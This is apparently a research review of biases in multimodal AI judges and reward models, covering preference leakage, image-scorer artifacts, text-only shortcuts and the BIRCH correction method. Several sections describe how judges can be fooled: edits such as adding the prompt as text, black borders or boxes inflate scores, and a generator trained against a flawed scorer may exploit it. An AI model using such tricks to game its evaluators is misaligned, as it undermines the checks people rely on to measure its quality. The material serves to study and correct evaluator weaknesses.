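A judge can favour a generator if the judge is related to the model that wrote the generator's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting score inflation "preference leakage" in *Preference Leakage*. The judge may be the model that wrote the data, a further-trained version of it, or another model from the same family. The generator, which they call the student, picks up features such as format and wording from the data, and the judge then rewards those features.

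To test this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two student models on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against one another. The student models had no instruction training beforehand, which reduces the chance that they had already learned from another model's answers.

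For two students i and j, named after the models that wrote their training data, let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives student i. The preference leakage score averages two relative advantages:

advantage of i = [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j)

AVG(i, j) = ½ [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)]

The formula for j's advantage is the same with the letters swapped. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, both advantages are (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%, and the leakage score is also 20%.

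These are the average scores over two benchmarks:

| Pair of data writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

This is better evidence about cause than a correlation between related models, because the copies of each student differ only in their training data. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the related model. But the large scores all involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's student about as much as its own, and the score would be near zero. The effect could also depend on something specific to Gemini.

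In a further test, the smallest student models had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn repeated surface features such as format. If so, one-sentence captions may show less leakage than longer answers, because they have less format to copy.

Preference leakage could explain why LLaVA-1.5 favours its successors, since they inherited some of its data or data from its relatives. Testing this would require training copies of one captioning model on captions from different source models, then comparing the scores each source model gives the copies. Testing whether the reused connector also contributes would require varying it separately from the training data. Comparing finished models such as LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT can't separate the two effects, because they share both the connector and training data.

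## Critics of generated images and the artifacts of particular generators

A text judge can acquire a preference through a generator's training data, but scorers of generated images can acquire one more directly because they train on the generators' pictures. Researchers also use scorers such as HPS v2 on images from generators built after the scorers were trained.

A scorer trained on comparisons between generated images may reward the typical look of the generators that won most often in its training data. It may also miss a defect that appeared in all of its training images or in none of them.

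Both faults can arise from Bradley–Terry training. Take a simplified scorer that adds up weighted features of an image. When people prefer image A to image B, each training step changes the weight on feature k in proportion to

(1 − p) × [x(k, A) − x(k, B)]

Here x(k, A) is the amount of feature k in image A, and p is the probability that the scorer already gives to A winning. If the better generator also uses more saturated colour, the bracket is usually positive for saturation, so the weight on saturation grows even if people chose those images for their accurate detail. If every picture of a train has wheels that merge into the track, the bracket is zero for this defect, and the scorer never learns to penalise it. The same happens if no picture has the defect. Real scorers are more complicated and may have learned something about wheels in earlier training, but their preference training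 also depends only on differences within pairs.

### Defects, habits and traces

Merged wheels are a visible defect and should lower an image's score. Saturated colour is a stylistic habit and should affect the score only if the prompt calls for a certain style or the scorer is supposed to predict taste. A generator may also leave regularities in the pixels that people can't see but an image encoder can detect, and these should never affect the score.

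A critic that seems to favour one generator may just favour a type of image, such as illustrations. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes a detector of AI-made images that gave real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages higher scores than real photographs, by 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations. The detector was partly responding to the type of image rather than its source. Researchers could check for this in a critic by having it score real images in several styles.

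### Edits that raise a judge's score

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether editing an image can raise its score without improving its match to the prompt. They used DALL-E 3 to generate 500 images of people, animals, illustrations, and indoor and outdoor scenes, and deliberately made many of them differ from their prompts. Eight multimodal models scored how well each image matched its prompt, both before and after an edit.

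The eight kinds of edit were higher brightness, a change in tone (gamma correction), black borders, boxes around objects, a beauty filter for faces, and three kinds of added text. The added text was a keyword from the prompt, the whole prompt, or the words "Reference Image". The table gives the range of changes in average score across picture types for four of the edits and five of the judges.

| Judge | Brightness | Black borders | Whole prompt as text | Boxes around objects |
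|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.1% to +6.4% | +1.6% to +11.1% | +4.0% to +7.0% | −1.5% to +18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +1.7% to +11.1% | +2.3% to +17.1% | +3.0% to +10.9% | −8.0% to +6.6% |
| GPT-4o | −2.2% to +13.7% | −6.1% to +13.7% | +7.5% to +44.1% | +5.7% to +80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.0% to +4.9% | +0.8% to +5.2% | +5.8% to +12.6% | −6.9% to +5.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.4% to +15.8% | +1.2% to +20.9% | +39.1% to +109.6% | −5.8% to +28.4% |

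The largest percentage increases come from low starting scores. LLaVA's 109.6% rise, for example, was from 0.83 to 1.74. Still, adding the prompt as text raised the average score for every judge and every type of picture, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The evidence for the other edits is more mixed than Hwang and colleagues suggest. They count an edit as successful if it raises the average score at all. By that test, 65% of the edits worked on GPT-4o mini and 68% on GPT-4o, but about 50% would pass through random variation alone. The words "Reference Image" lowered GPT-4o's average for all five types of picture. The beauty filter raised the scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four.

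It is also unclear whether every increase made the scores less accurate. Boxes may help a judge find and count objects. GPT-4o gave the animal pictures an average of 0.67 without boxes and 1.19 with them, while people gave the original pictures 2.52. If the two scales are the same, the boxes moved GPT-4o's average closer to the human average. Hwang and colleagues have a human score for every image, so they could check whether the edits made the judges agree with people more or less.

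The edits also affected pairwise comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini compared two sets of images that DALL-E 3 had made from the same prompts with the same settings. In four of the five domains, the first set won no more often than the second before Hwang and colleagues edited it, but more often afterward. Telling the judge to disregard superficial changes barely helped, since black borders still raised its scores by 10.1%, compared with 10.4% under the standard prompt.

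These results show that irrelevant visual features can change a judge's score, so a generator that makes brighter pictures might gain an advantage. But all the images came from DALL-E 3, so the results don't establish that any generator benefits in this way.

### Defects that judges overlook

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026) examines what judges pay attention to. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. Each pair went to one researcher, who judged it overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. Several multimodal models also judged the pairs this way.

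People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings did correlate strongly with that attribute. Claude and GPT-4o both emphasized aesthetics, as people did, but GPT-4o's ratings of the different attributes were only weakly correlated with one another.

Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the models judge images differently from people. That may be right, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. A person who likes a picture may rate all its attributes generously, which would strengthen the correlations in the human ratings. Noise would weaken the correlations in GPT-4o's ratings, and those ratings were probably noisy, since they correlated with human ratings at only 0.35 for artifacts and 0.40 for anatomy.

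A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a visual blind spot. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with joints outside the normal range, and asked a human evaluator, Claude and GPT-4o whether each body was anatomically correct. The human was right 78.2% of the time, while Claude (52.0%) and GPT-4o (51.6%) did about as well as guessing. The models often labelled normal but dynamic poses, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their judgments did not improve.

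A lack of training examples may not fully explain this failure. The best model that Parthasarathy and colleagues fine-tuned scored only 57.6% on anatomy, compared with 91.2% on whether objects were in the right positions. However, these synthetic examples made up only a small part of its training data.

Newer judges also seem to have trouble with visible defects. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.832 when judging whether an edited image followed the instruction but only 0.446 when judging its visual quality. GPT-4.1 scored 0.747 and 0.534 respectively. Several weak judges scored below 0.3 on visual quality, so guessing would probably score below 0.5, but the gap between each model's two scores is large.

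Critics may miss errors in generated images partly because they expect to see the usual features. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models were asked to count features in altered pictures of animals and logos, and they mostly gave the usual number instead of the number shown. A judge with this bias would overlook an extra leg whichever generator drew it. GPT-4.1 gave the usual answer 88.73% of the time on pictures made by GPT-4o, so it had no clear advantage on images from its own model family. But the animals came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and the logos from GPT-4o, so the effect of the generator is hard to separate from that of the subject.

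### Older scorers and newer generators

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on images from more recent generators. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making images from text, editing images, writing answers that mix text and images, and visual reasoning. The text-to-image pairs come from eight generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Three annotators judged each of these pairs without knowing which generators had made the images.

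Gemini 3 Pro did best on the text-to-image pairs, with 74.4% accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70.5%. The specialised scorers did much worse. HPSv3 reached 60.2%, PickScore 58.6%, HPS v2 54.7% and ImageReward 54.0%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers did badly because they were trained on images from much weaker generators. This is plausible, but their results don't separate the age of the training images from other differences between the scorers. HPSv3, for instance, has newer training data than HPS v2 but also uses a much more capable base model. PickScore is an older scorer built on CLIP, yet it came within two points of HPSv3.

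They also compared pairs from the same generator with pairs from two different generators. These are the text-to-image results:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 11.9 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in capability, which make the better image easier to identify. This probably explains much of it, but a judge could also gain accuracy by recognising a generator's look. People preferred GPT-Image-1 in 60.4% of its comparisons and FLUX in 36.8%. A rule that always chose the more popular generator, without checking the image against the prompt, would be right on most pairs from different generators and about half the time on pairs from the same one. This rule's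 accuracy is worth calculating, because a judge that can't beat it on pairs from different generators may not be examining individual images.

The benchmark may also understate biases that many judges share. Before collecting human preferences for the generation and editing tasks, Hu and colleagues removed pairs they considered easy, which were those where at least 90% of the verdicts from nine judge models agreed. This filter would also have removed any pair where nearly all the judges wrongly preferred a glossy image.

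*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reports that a later, much smaller judge averaged 77.0% across the four tasks, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. On 4,000 pairs, this lead is only about one standard error. Neither paper reports the judges' errors for each generator.

### Answers that contain pictures

Hu and colleagues break down the reasoning task results by response format. Some answers consist only of text, while others include pictures made during the reasoning. When GPT-5 compared one answer of each kind, it was right 88.2% of the time if the correct choice included a picture and 38.9% of the time if the correct choice was text only.

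GPT-4.1 had an even stronger preference for answers with pictures. Across both kinds of error combined, its accuracy was about 85% when the better answer had a picture and 12% when it did not, so it chose the answer with a picture about as often when that answer was worse as when it was better. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, with accuracies of about 86% and 70% in the same two cases.

The preference resembles informativeness bias, since a picture makes an answer look more thorough. It could also become a model preference on a leaderboard. Hu and colleagues built agents that draw while they reason, and a judge with this preference would favor those agents even when their drawings didn't help.

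### A preference for AI-made images

Some of the best evidence that image encoders respond to an image's source comes from research on image search. Text-image retrieval models rank images by how well they match a written query, much as CLIPScore rates how well an image matches its prompt. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) paired real photographs with images that Stable Diffusion XL generated from the photographs' captions, then mixed the two in one collection.

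People thought the real photograph was more relevant to the query in about 46% of cases and the AI-made image in about 13%, with the rest equal. But most of the six retrieval models tended to rank the AI-made images higher. The strongest example was FLAVA, a model pre-trained on large numbers of images and captions. On photographs from the Flickr30k dataset and their AI-made counterparts, it had these scores for the relevance of its top result:

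| Collection | Real images | AI-made images |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind searched separately | 38.70 | 41.59 |
| Both kinds mixed | 5.44 | 37.61 |

FLAVA ranked images about equally well within each collection, so its bias barely showed until the two kinds were ranked together. Similarly, a critic's accuracy could look normal on each generator's images separately, even if the critic added a constant bonus to the score of every image from one generator.

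FLAVA was an extreme case, as the other five models favoured the AI-made images by less than 4 points on the mixed Flickr30k collection, and BEiT-3 showed almost no difference. Xu and colleagues also found that the preference grew when they replaced more of one model's training photographs with AI-made images. *Generative Ghost* (2025) describes a similar preference for AI-made videos, and this preference also grew as the share of such videos in the training data increased.

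To look for a cause, Xu and colleagues trained a model to remove the extra score and studied how its internal representations changed. The correction was similar for AI-made images with very different subjects, which suggests that the images share some feature unrelated to their content. Because people judged only the images' relevance, that feature could be a visible style such as smooth lighting, even though Xu and colleagues call the effect invisible. The study used only one generator, Stable Diffusion XL, so it can't show whether the models favoured AI-made images in general or just that generator's look.

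### When a generator trains against the scorer

Best-of-n sampling can make the look that a scorer prefers more common. Suppose that an image's quality and its glossiness vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that

score = quality + 0.5 × glossiness

Choosing the best of eight images then raises average quality by about 1.27 standard deviations and glossiness by about 0.64. Training that rewards the same score can repeat this effect many times, and glossiness may keep rising after quality stops improving.

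Mild selection seems useful in practice. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the best of eight FLUX images, FLUX's score on another benchmark rose from 73% to 79%. They didn't report whether the chosen images also had a more uniform style.

Hwang and colleagues warn that flawed judges could pass their errors on to generators during training, but they didn't train a generator to test this. A direct test would train one generator against a scorer and have people rate its images at regular intervals, without knowing which stage of training each image came from. If the scorer's ratings kept rising after the human ratings had levelled off, the generator would be exploiting the scorer. Scoring the same images with a second scorer, trained on pictures from other generators, would help show whether only the first scorer rates the learned style highly.

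### Holding out whole generators

To show that a scorer's bias comes from the generators in its training data, researchers need to vary those generators, for example by training two copies of the scorer on the same amount of data, one with images from generator G and one without. The second copy's data would also have to leave out closely related generators, since a newer version of G may produce images with the same look.

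Both copies would then compare G's images with other generators' images for the same prompts, using only pairs that people rated as equally good. An unbiased scorer should choose G about half the time, so

bias towards G = share of these pairs in which the scorer chooses G − 50%

If only the copy trained on G's images favours G, the scorer has learned to reward G's recurring features or traces. If both copies favour G, they are probably rewarding a feature that G shares with other generators. Repeating the test for each generator would show whether the pattern is general.

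Testing for missed defects requires a separate comparison. People would mark the visible defects in each image, and researchers would then check how often each copy of the scorer prefers a defective image to a sound one. The defects should be equally serious for every generator, because the scorer could look better on images from a generator whose mistakes are more obvious.

None of these studies meets the full standard:

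| Study | Generators | What is missing | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | A second generator | Irrelevant visual features can change scores |
| Parthasarathy and colleagues | 14 open models | Held-out generators and errors for each one | Judges miss some anatomical defects |
| Hu and colleagues | Eight for text-to-image | Equal-quality pairs and critic errors for each generator | Older scorers do badly on newer images |
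| Xu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL and real photographs | A second generator | Some encoders favour AI-made images |
| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same subjects from both, and a judging task | Models miscount altered images from either source |

Hu and colleagues come closest to testing critics only on unfamiliar generators. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 date from 2023, before any of the eight text-to-image generators existed. But there is no matching test on familiar generators, and human preferences aren't equal across the eight. Xu and colleagues control best for quality, because people rated the real photographs at least as relevant as the generated images in most cases. Their results support a general preference for AI-made images, and those of Hwang and colleagues support a sensitivity to certain visual features, but neither study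 shows a bias specific to one generator.

The full test would need about 900 equal-quality pairs for each generator to detect a five-point bias at three standard errors. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has only about 430 text-to-image pairs from different generators, so each generator appears in roughly 110 of them. However, Hu and colleagues collected human judgments on about 5,900 pairs for the benchmark's three generation and editing tasks and kept 3,000, discarding the rest because annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. The pairs without a clear preference would be a good starting point for this test.

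## How training gives a critic its shortcuts

Critics of text about images can pick up shortcuts much as image scorers do, because many of them are also trained on pairs. A reward model receives an image, a question and two answers, and each training step raises the score of the preferred answer. If the wording alone reveals which answer is preferred, the model can do well without using the image.

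### How wording crowds out the image

These reward models usually use the same Bradley–Terry formula as the image scorers. The loss for one pair is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference. A model that guesses has a p of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If a cue in the wording raises p to 0.98, the loss falls to 0.02. The size of each training step is proportional to 1 − p, so the steps become 25 times smaller. The model then learns almost nothing more from that pair, including how to use the image.

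The shortcut fails when the cue stops matching the preferred answer. Suppose a developer makes the worse answers by adding false details to good ones, and most of these details are unrequested, such as a passenger waving from a train. A critic could learn to reject any answer with unrequested details. It would do well on new pairs made the same way, but it would also reject a correct answer that mentions potted plants that are in the image but that nobody asked about.

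### Reward models on unfamiliar data

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in three public datasets of preference pairs. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from several models. In POVID, the worse answers are good answers with hallucinations added. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the corrected version is the preferred one. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the open model InternVL2-8B, and tested each one on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

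| Training data | Accuracy on VLFeedback | On POVID | On RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The reward models averaged 91.4% on their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID and no better than guessing on RLHF-V. Dataset size explains little of this gap. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from about 79,000 instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

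To find out how much the wording gave away, they removed the images. These are the results on each model's own dataset:

| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Reward models given only text did almost as well as those also given images, so the wording is usually enough to identify the preferred answer in these datasets. The text-only models did poorly on unfamiliar datasets, which means the cues they had learned were partly specific to each dataset.

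Models trained with images also relied on the wording, since they lost only 2.8 points of accuracy on average when tested without images. Many verdicts can change with little loss of accuracy, as in the earlier tests without images, but few changed on POVID. Accuracy there was 100% with images, so any changed verdict would be an error, and the fall to 98.8% means that only 1.2% of verdicts changed.

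Length alone does not explain the text-only models' accuracy. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs. A model that had learned only "longer is better" from RLHF-V would therefore be right on about 68% of RLHF-V pairs and 32% of POVID pairs, but the actual accuracies were 87.0% and 75.0%. The text-only models also stayed nearly as accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length.

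In POVID, the added hallucinations are often details irrelevant to the question, like the waving passenger. After Li and colleagues slightly edited the two answers in one such pair, both the ordinary and the text-only reward model scored the wrong one higher. This single example doesn't show how much of the shortcut this cue explains.

Li and colleagues also divided pairs from unfamiliar datasets into those the text-only models judged correctly from wording cues and those they judged incorrectly. The ordinary reward models were 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only models got wrong, with gaps from 14.2 to 57.5 points. The researchers interpret the gap as a measure of dependence on text shortcuts. Some of the gap would appear anyway, because any model does worse on difficult or mislabelled pairs. Testing an unrelated critic on the same two groups would show how much is due to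 difficulty.

### Training on the pairs that wording can't settle

Their correction is to train an ordinary reward model and a text-only one side by side, and to multiply the ordinary model's loss on each pair by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + ordinary loss)

A pair with a text-only loss of 2.0 and an ordinary loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8. If the text-only loss is 0.05 instead, the weight drops to 0.09, because the text-only model can already predict the preferred response from the wording. Developers can discard the text-only model after training, so the corrected critic takes no more compute to run than an uncorrected one.

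Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the model's own dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method also improved accuracy on unfamiliar data for smaller versions of the model, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion.

This is fairly strong evidence that the training pairs cause the failure, because the data and the type of model stayed the same and only the weights on the pairs changed. It's less clear that the benefit comes entirely from removing text shortcuts, because the method also shifts training towards harder pairs, which might help for other reasons. Weighting pairs by some other measure of difficulty would test this.

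Li and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o scored the chosen answers on benchmarks for general visual skills (MM-Vet), helpfulness (LLaVA-Bench) and avoiding hallucinations (MMHal-V). Each cell gives the result with the ordinary reward model, then with the corrected one.

| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
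|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

The corrected model did better in all nine comparisons. In three cases, choosing answers with the ordinary reward model gave a lower score than not choosing, most clearly for RLHF-V on MM-Vet. A critic that is 87% accurate on its own dataset can therefore make a generator's output worse. But the scores depend on GPT-4o, which also has a strong informativeness bias, so they are an unreliable measure of how much the answers improved.

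### Training judges on altered answers

A critic can turn out badly for reasons other than ignoring the image in training. Park and colleagues found that two judges made over half of their errors on visual questions that they answered correctly when asked directly. The researchers think the judges adopted the answer's description of the image in place of their own, and tried to correct this with a training set in which right and wrong answers differ only in the visual claim.

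Each example starts with a correct answer from an existing preference dataset. A generative model then changes a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, and keeps the reasoning. A third answer has a false detail and faulty reasoning as well. For the train, with two seats in each car, the three answers might be:

- Four cars, so eight seats.
- Six cars, so twelve seats.
- Six cars, so ten seats.

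An automatic check discards altered answers in which the intended change didn't take effect. The main training set has about 3,000 examples.

The judge scores the three answers, and training rewards it for ranking them in the order above. The correct order earns 1, one swap of neighbouring answers earns 2/3, two such swaps earn 1/3, and the reverse order earns 0. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples five verdicts on the same example and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the rewards are 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, the average is 2/3, so the first two verdicts become more likely and the last becomes less likely.

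A judge can earn much of this reward without using the image. If it spotted only faulty reasoning, it would always rank the third answer last and order the other two at random, for an average reward of 5/6. The comparison within each group still favours verdicts that get the visual detail right, but only the remaining sixth of the reward depends on that detail.

Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B this way, and its error rate on answers with one false visual detail fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. The training targeted errors on questions the model could answer directly, and these fell more, from 14.1% to 7.6% of comparisons. Errors on questions it couldn't answer fell from 9.4% to 6.7%.

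The main doubt is whether the judge learned to check the image or to recognise altered text. POVID's worse answers also contain inserted errors, and reward models could identify them almost perfectly from the wording. This test uses the same kind of altered answers as training, so any wording that marks them in training could also mark them in the test. Repeating the test without the images would help settle the question, because a judge that had learned to check the image should lose most of its advantage.

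The gains were smaller on the human-labelled answers of MLLM-as-a-Judge. The trained judge's accuracy on pairs without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. A second judge, built on Qwen3-VL-4B, improved from 66.3% to 69.1%. GPT-4o scored 73.6%.

Park and colleagues also claim that their trained judges match GPT-4o when scoring single answers, reporting average correlations of 0.466 and 0.457, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. But averaging the correlations on the 14 datasets gives only 0.350 and 0.381 for the judges, while the same calculation does give 0.439 for GPT-4o. They may have pooled the results differently, but the claim seems doubtful.

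Their comparison of training methods suggests that the altered answers were not the main source of the improvement on this benchmark. With 10,000 examples in each run, ordinary preference pairs raised the correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.454, altered pairs raised it to 0.458, and altered answers with the ranking reward raised it to 0.476. The comparison doesn't include the test with false visual details, where the altered answers would be most likely to help.

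### Labels from GPT models and inherited weaknesses

A fine-tuned critic can also learn the faults of whoever labelled its training data. Xiong and colleagues made LLaVA-Critic by fine-tuning two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision on about 113,000 examples, and GPT models supplied about 87% of the verdicts in that data. GPT-4o provided the score and explanation for all 72,782 pointwise examples. Of the roughly 40,100 pairs, GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback determined the preference or tie in 25,000, and people determined the preferences in the other 15,100.

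GPT-4o also wrote the reasons for the preference in each pair, after that preference was already fixed. LLaVA-Critic learned to reproduce these reasons along with the verdicts, and because an explanation is much longer than a score, most of the words it learned to predict came from GPT-4o's explanations. This might teach a critic more about justifying verdicts than about reaching them, though this is speculation.

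LLaVA-Critic may well have inherited some biases from its training. GPT-4V gave higher scores to padded answers, and GPT-4o favours the more informative answer. About three quarters of LLaVA-Critic's pairs come from VLFeedback and RLHF-V, where the wording usually reveals which answer is preferred. In the chart study by Laskar and colleagues, LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest length bias of the 13 models.

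None of this proves that the labels or the pairs caused the bias. For instance, apart from ties, Xiong and colleagues used only VLFeedback pairs with a clear gap in ratings, so their selection may contain different cues from the full dataset.

Lee and colleagues measured how LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision, which its developers fine-tuned from the older LLaVA-1.5, respond to changes in the input. MM-JudgeBias has nine kinds of change. For the five that should lower the score, such as removing the question, the measure is

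sensitivity = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

Sensitivity is 0 if the score stays the same or rises. For the four that should leave the score unchanged, the measure is

stability = 1 − |original score − new score| / largest possible change

If the score falls from 9 to 5 when the image is black, sensitivity is 4/8 = 0.5. The overall result is the average over the nine kinds of change. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would get 0 on five of them and 1 on four, for an average of 0.444.

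| Critic | Sensitivity to a black image | Sensitivity to an unrelated image | Average sensitivity | Average stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.872 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.376 | 0.943 | 0.628 |
| Prometheus-Vision-7B | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.338 | 0.793 | 0.540 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.384 | 0.785 | 0.563 |

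All four critics score below the benchmark-wide average of 0.679, and Prometheus-Vision is not far above a judge that never changes its score. Specialised training evidently doesn't guarantee that a critic will use the image. General models can also do badly. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.570 overall and only 0.049 with a black image.

The larger LLaVA-Critic did worse overall than the smaller one because its scores moved less in response to most changes, including changes that should have lowered them. Both models had the same training data, so the labels alone can't explain the difference.

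Lee and colleagues say that LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision both did better than their base models would be expected to, but that critic training left most of the weaknesses in place. They conclude that the base model's abilities remain important. This is plausible, but they report no results for either base model, so they don't measure what the critics inherited. Comparing the two critics doesn't isolate the base model's effect either, because they also differ in training data.

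Testing the base models on the benchmark would show what fine-tuning changed. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same examples with labels from different sources. Multi-Crit tested two critics built on the same Qwen model and found that fine-tuning can help or hurt.

Simple instructions may not undo what a critic has learned. When Lee and colleagues told LLaVA-Critic-7B to check the question, the image and the answer, its overall result fell from 0.647 to 0.600. The same instruction helped the two general models they gave it to.

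### A judge that rewarded pictures over sound

Critics can pass such faults on when they supply rewards. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about video with sound. In ordinary clips, the image and the sound usually agree. For example, a cello is on screen while a cello plays, so a model can answer a question about the sound from the image and still earn the full reward for a correct answer.

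To separate the two, Ma and Lin took pairs of clips with different answers to the same question and tested all four combinations of image and sound. For each combination, they measured how strongly the model favoured one clip's answer over the other's. The image effect is the average change in this preference when the image is swapped, and the audio effect is the same for the sound. They then calculated

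shortcut index = |image effect| / (|image effect| + |audio effect|)

The index should be 0 on questions about sound, but it was 0.478 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.554 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, so the image influenced the answers about as much as the sound did.

Ma and Lin tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, using judges to reward the model's descriptions of what it saw and heard. One judge scored the visual and audio descriptions separately, and the reward weighted the two scores equally. But the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often. After training, the image effect had grown while the audio effect had not, the opposite of what a question about sound requires. Ma and Lin conclude that the reward favoured visual descriptions.

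The judge's imbalance and the growth of the image effect were both measured, but the causal link between them is inferred. GRPO, which Ma and Lin also used, compares responses to the same prompt, so a score that every response receives doesn't affect training. If the judge awarded the visual score to 90% of responses and the audio score to 30%, the audio score would vary more and could influence training more.

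Training without any judge of the descriptions also raised the image effect, by about twice as much as the audio effect, so some of the growth might have happened without the judge. Repeating the run with the judge's two scores adjusted to have equal influence would test how much the imbalance contributed.

Ma and Lin provide stronger evidence that the training examples matter. They trained the model on all four combinations of image and sound. For questions about sound, they labelled each combination with the answer its sound supported, so the image no longer predicted the label. On 128 held-out groups of questions, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224, and when image and sound conflicted, the model's answers followed the sound 13.7 points more often. In a separate comparison, training only on the original clips reduced the index about a third as much and didn't make the answers follow the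 sound more often.

These models answer questions rather than judge answers, so the result may not fully apply to critics. The equivalent for a critic would be to pair the same two answers with two images, chosen so that a different answer is correct for each. A critic that relied only on the wording would be right only half the time.

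## Making the critic check the source image

Retraining a critic on altered examples requires new data and the model's weights, and outsiders don't have the weights of commercial judges such as GPT-4o. It is simpler to change the judging procedure so that the critic has to check the answers' claims against the image before it decides.

### BIRCH, step by step

Zou and colleagues designed BIRCH for judges with an informativeness bias. Before comparing two answers, the judge uses them to write a reference text, or anchor, which should be as detailed as the answers but free of their errors. In one example, an answer identifies the aeroplane in a picture as a Boeing 747, although the picture doesn't show which model it is. The detail goes through three steps:

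1. The judge corrects each answer against the image. It changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. The judge merges the corrected answers into the anchor, which keeps this correction along with the true details from both answers.
3. The judge compares the original answers with the anchor. "Boeing 747" now conflicts with a written statement, so the judge can count it as an error.

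The remark about the exact model matters because, if the judge had only deleted "Boeing 747", the anchor would not mention the model, and the judge could still mistake the name for a useful extra detail.

The table shows results on MLLM-as-a-Judge before and after BIRCH. Misleading pairs are again those in which people preferred the less informative answer.

| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Informativeness bias |
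|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 26.3% → 45.3% | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 29.3% → 50.7% | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% → 71.2% | 33.3% → 46.2% | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 39.1% → 44.4% | 29.5 → 27.5 |

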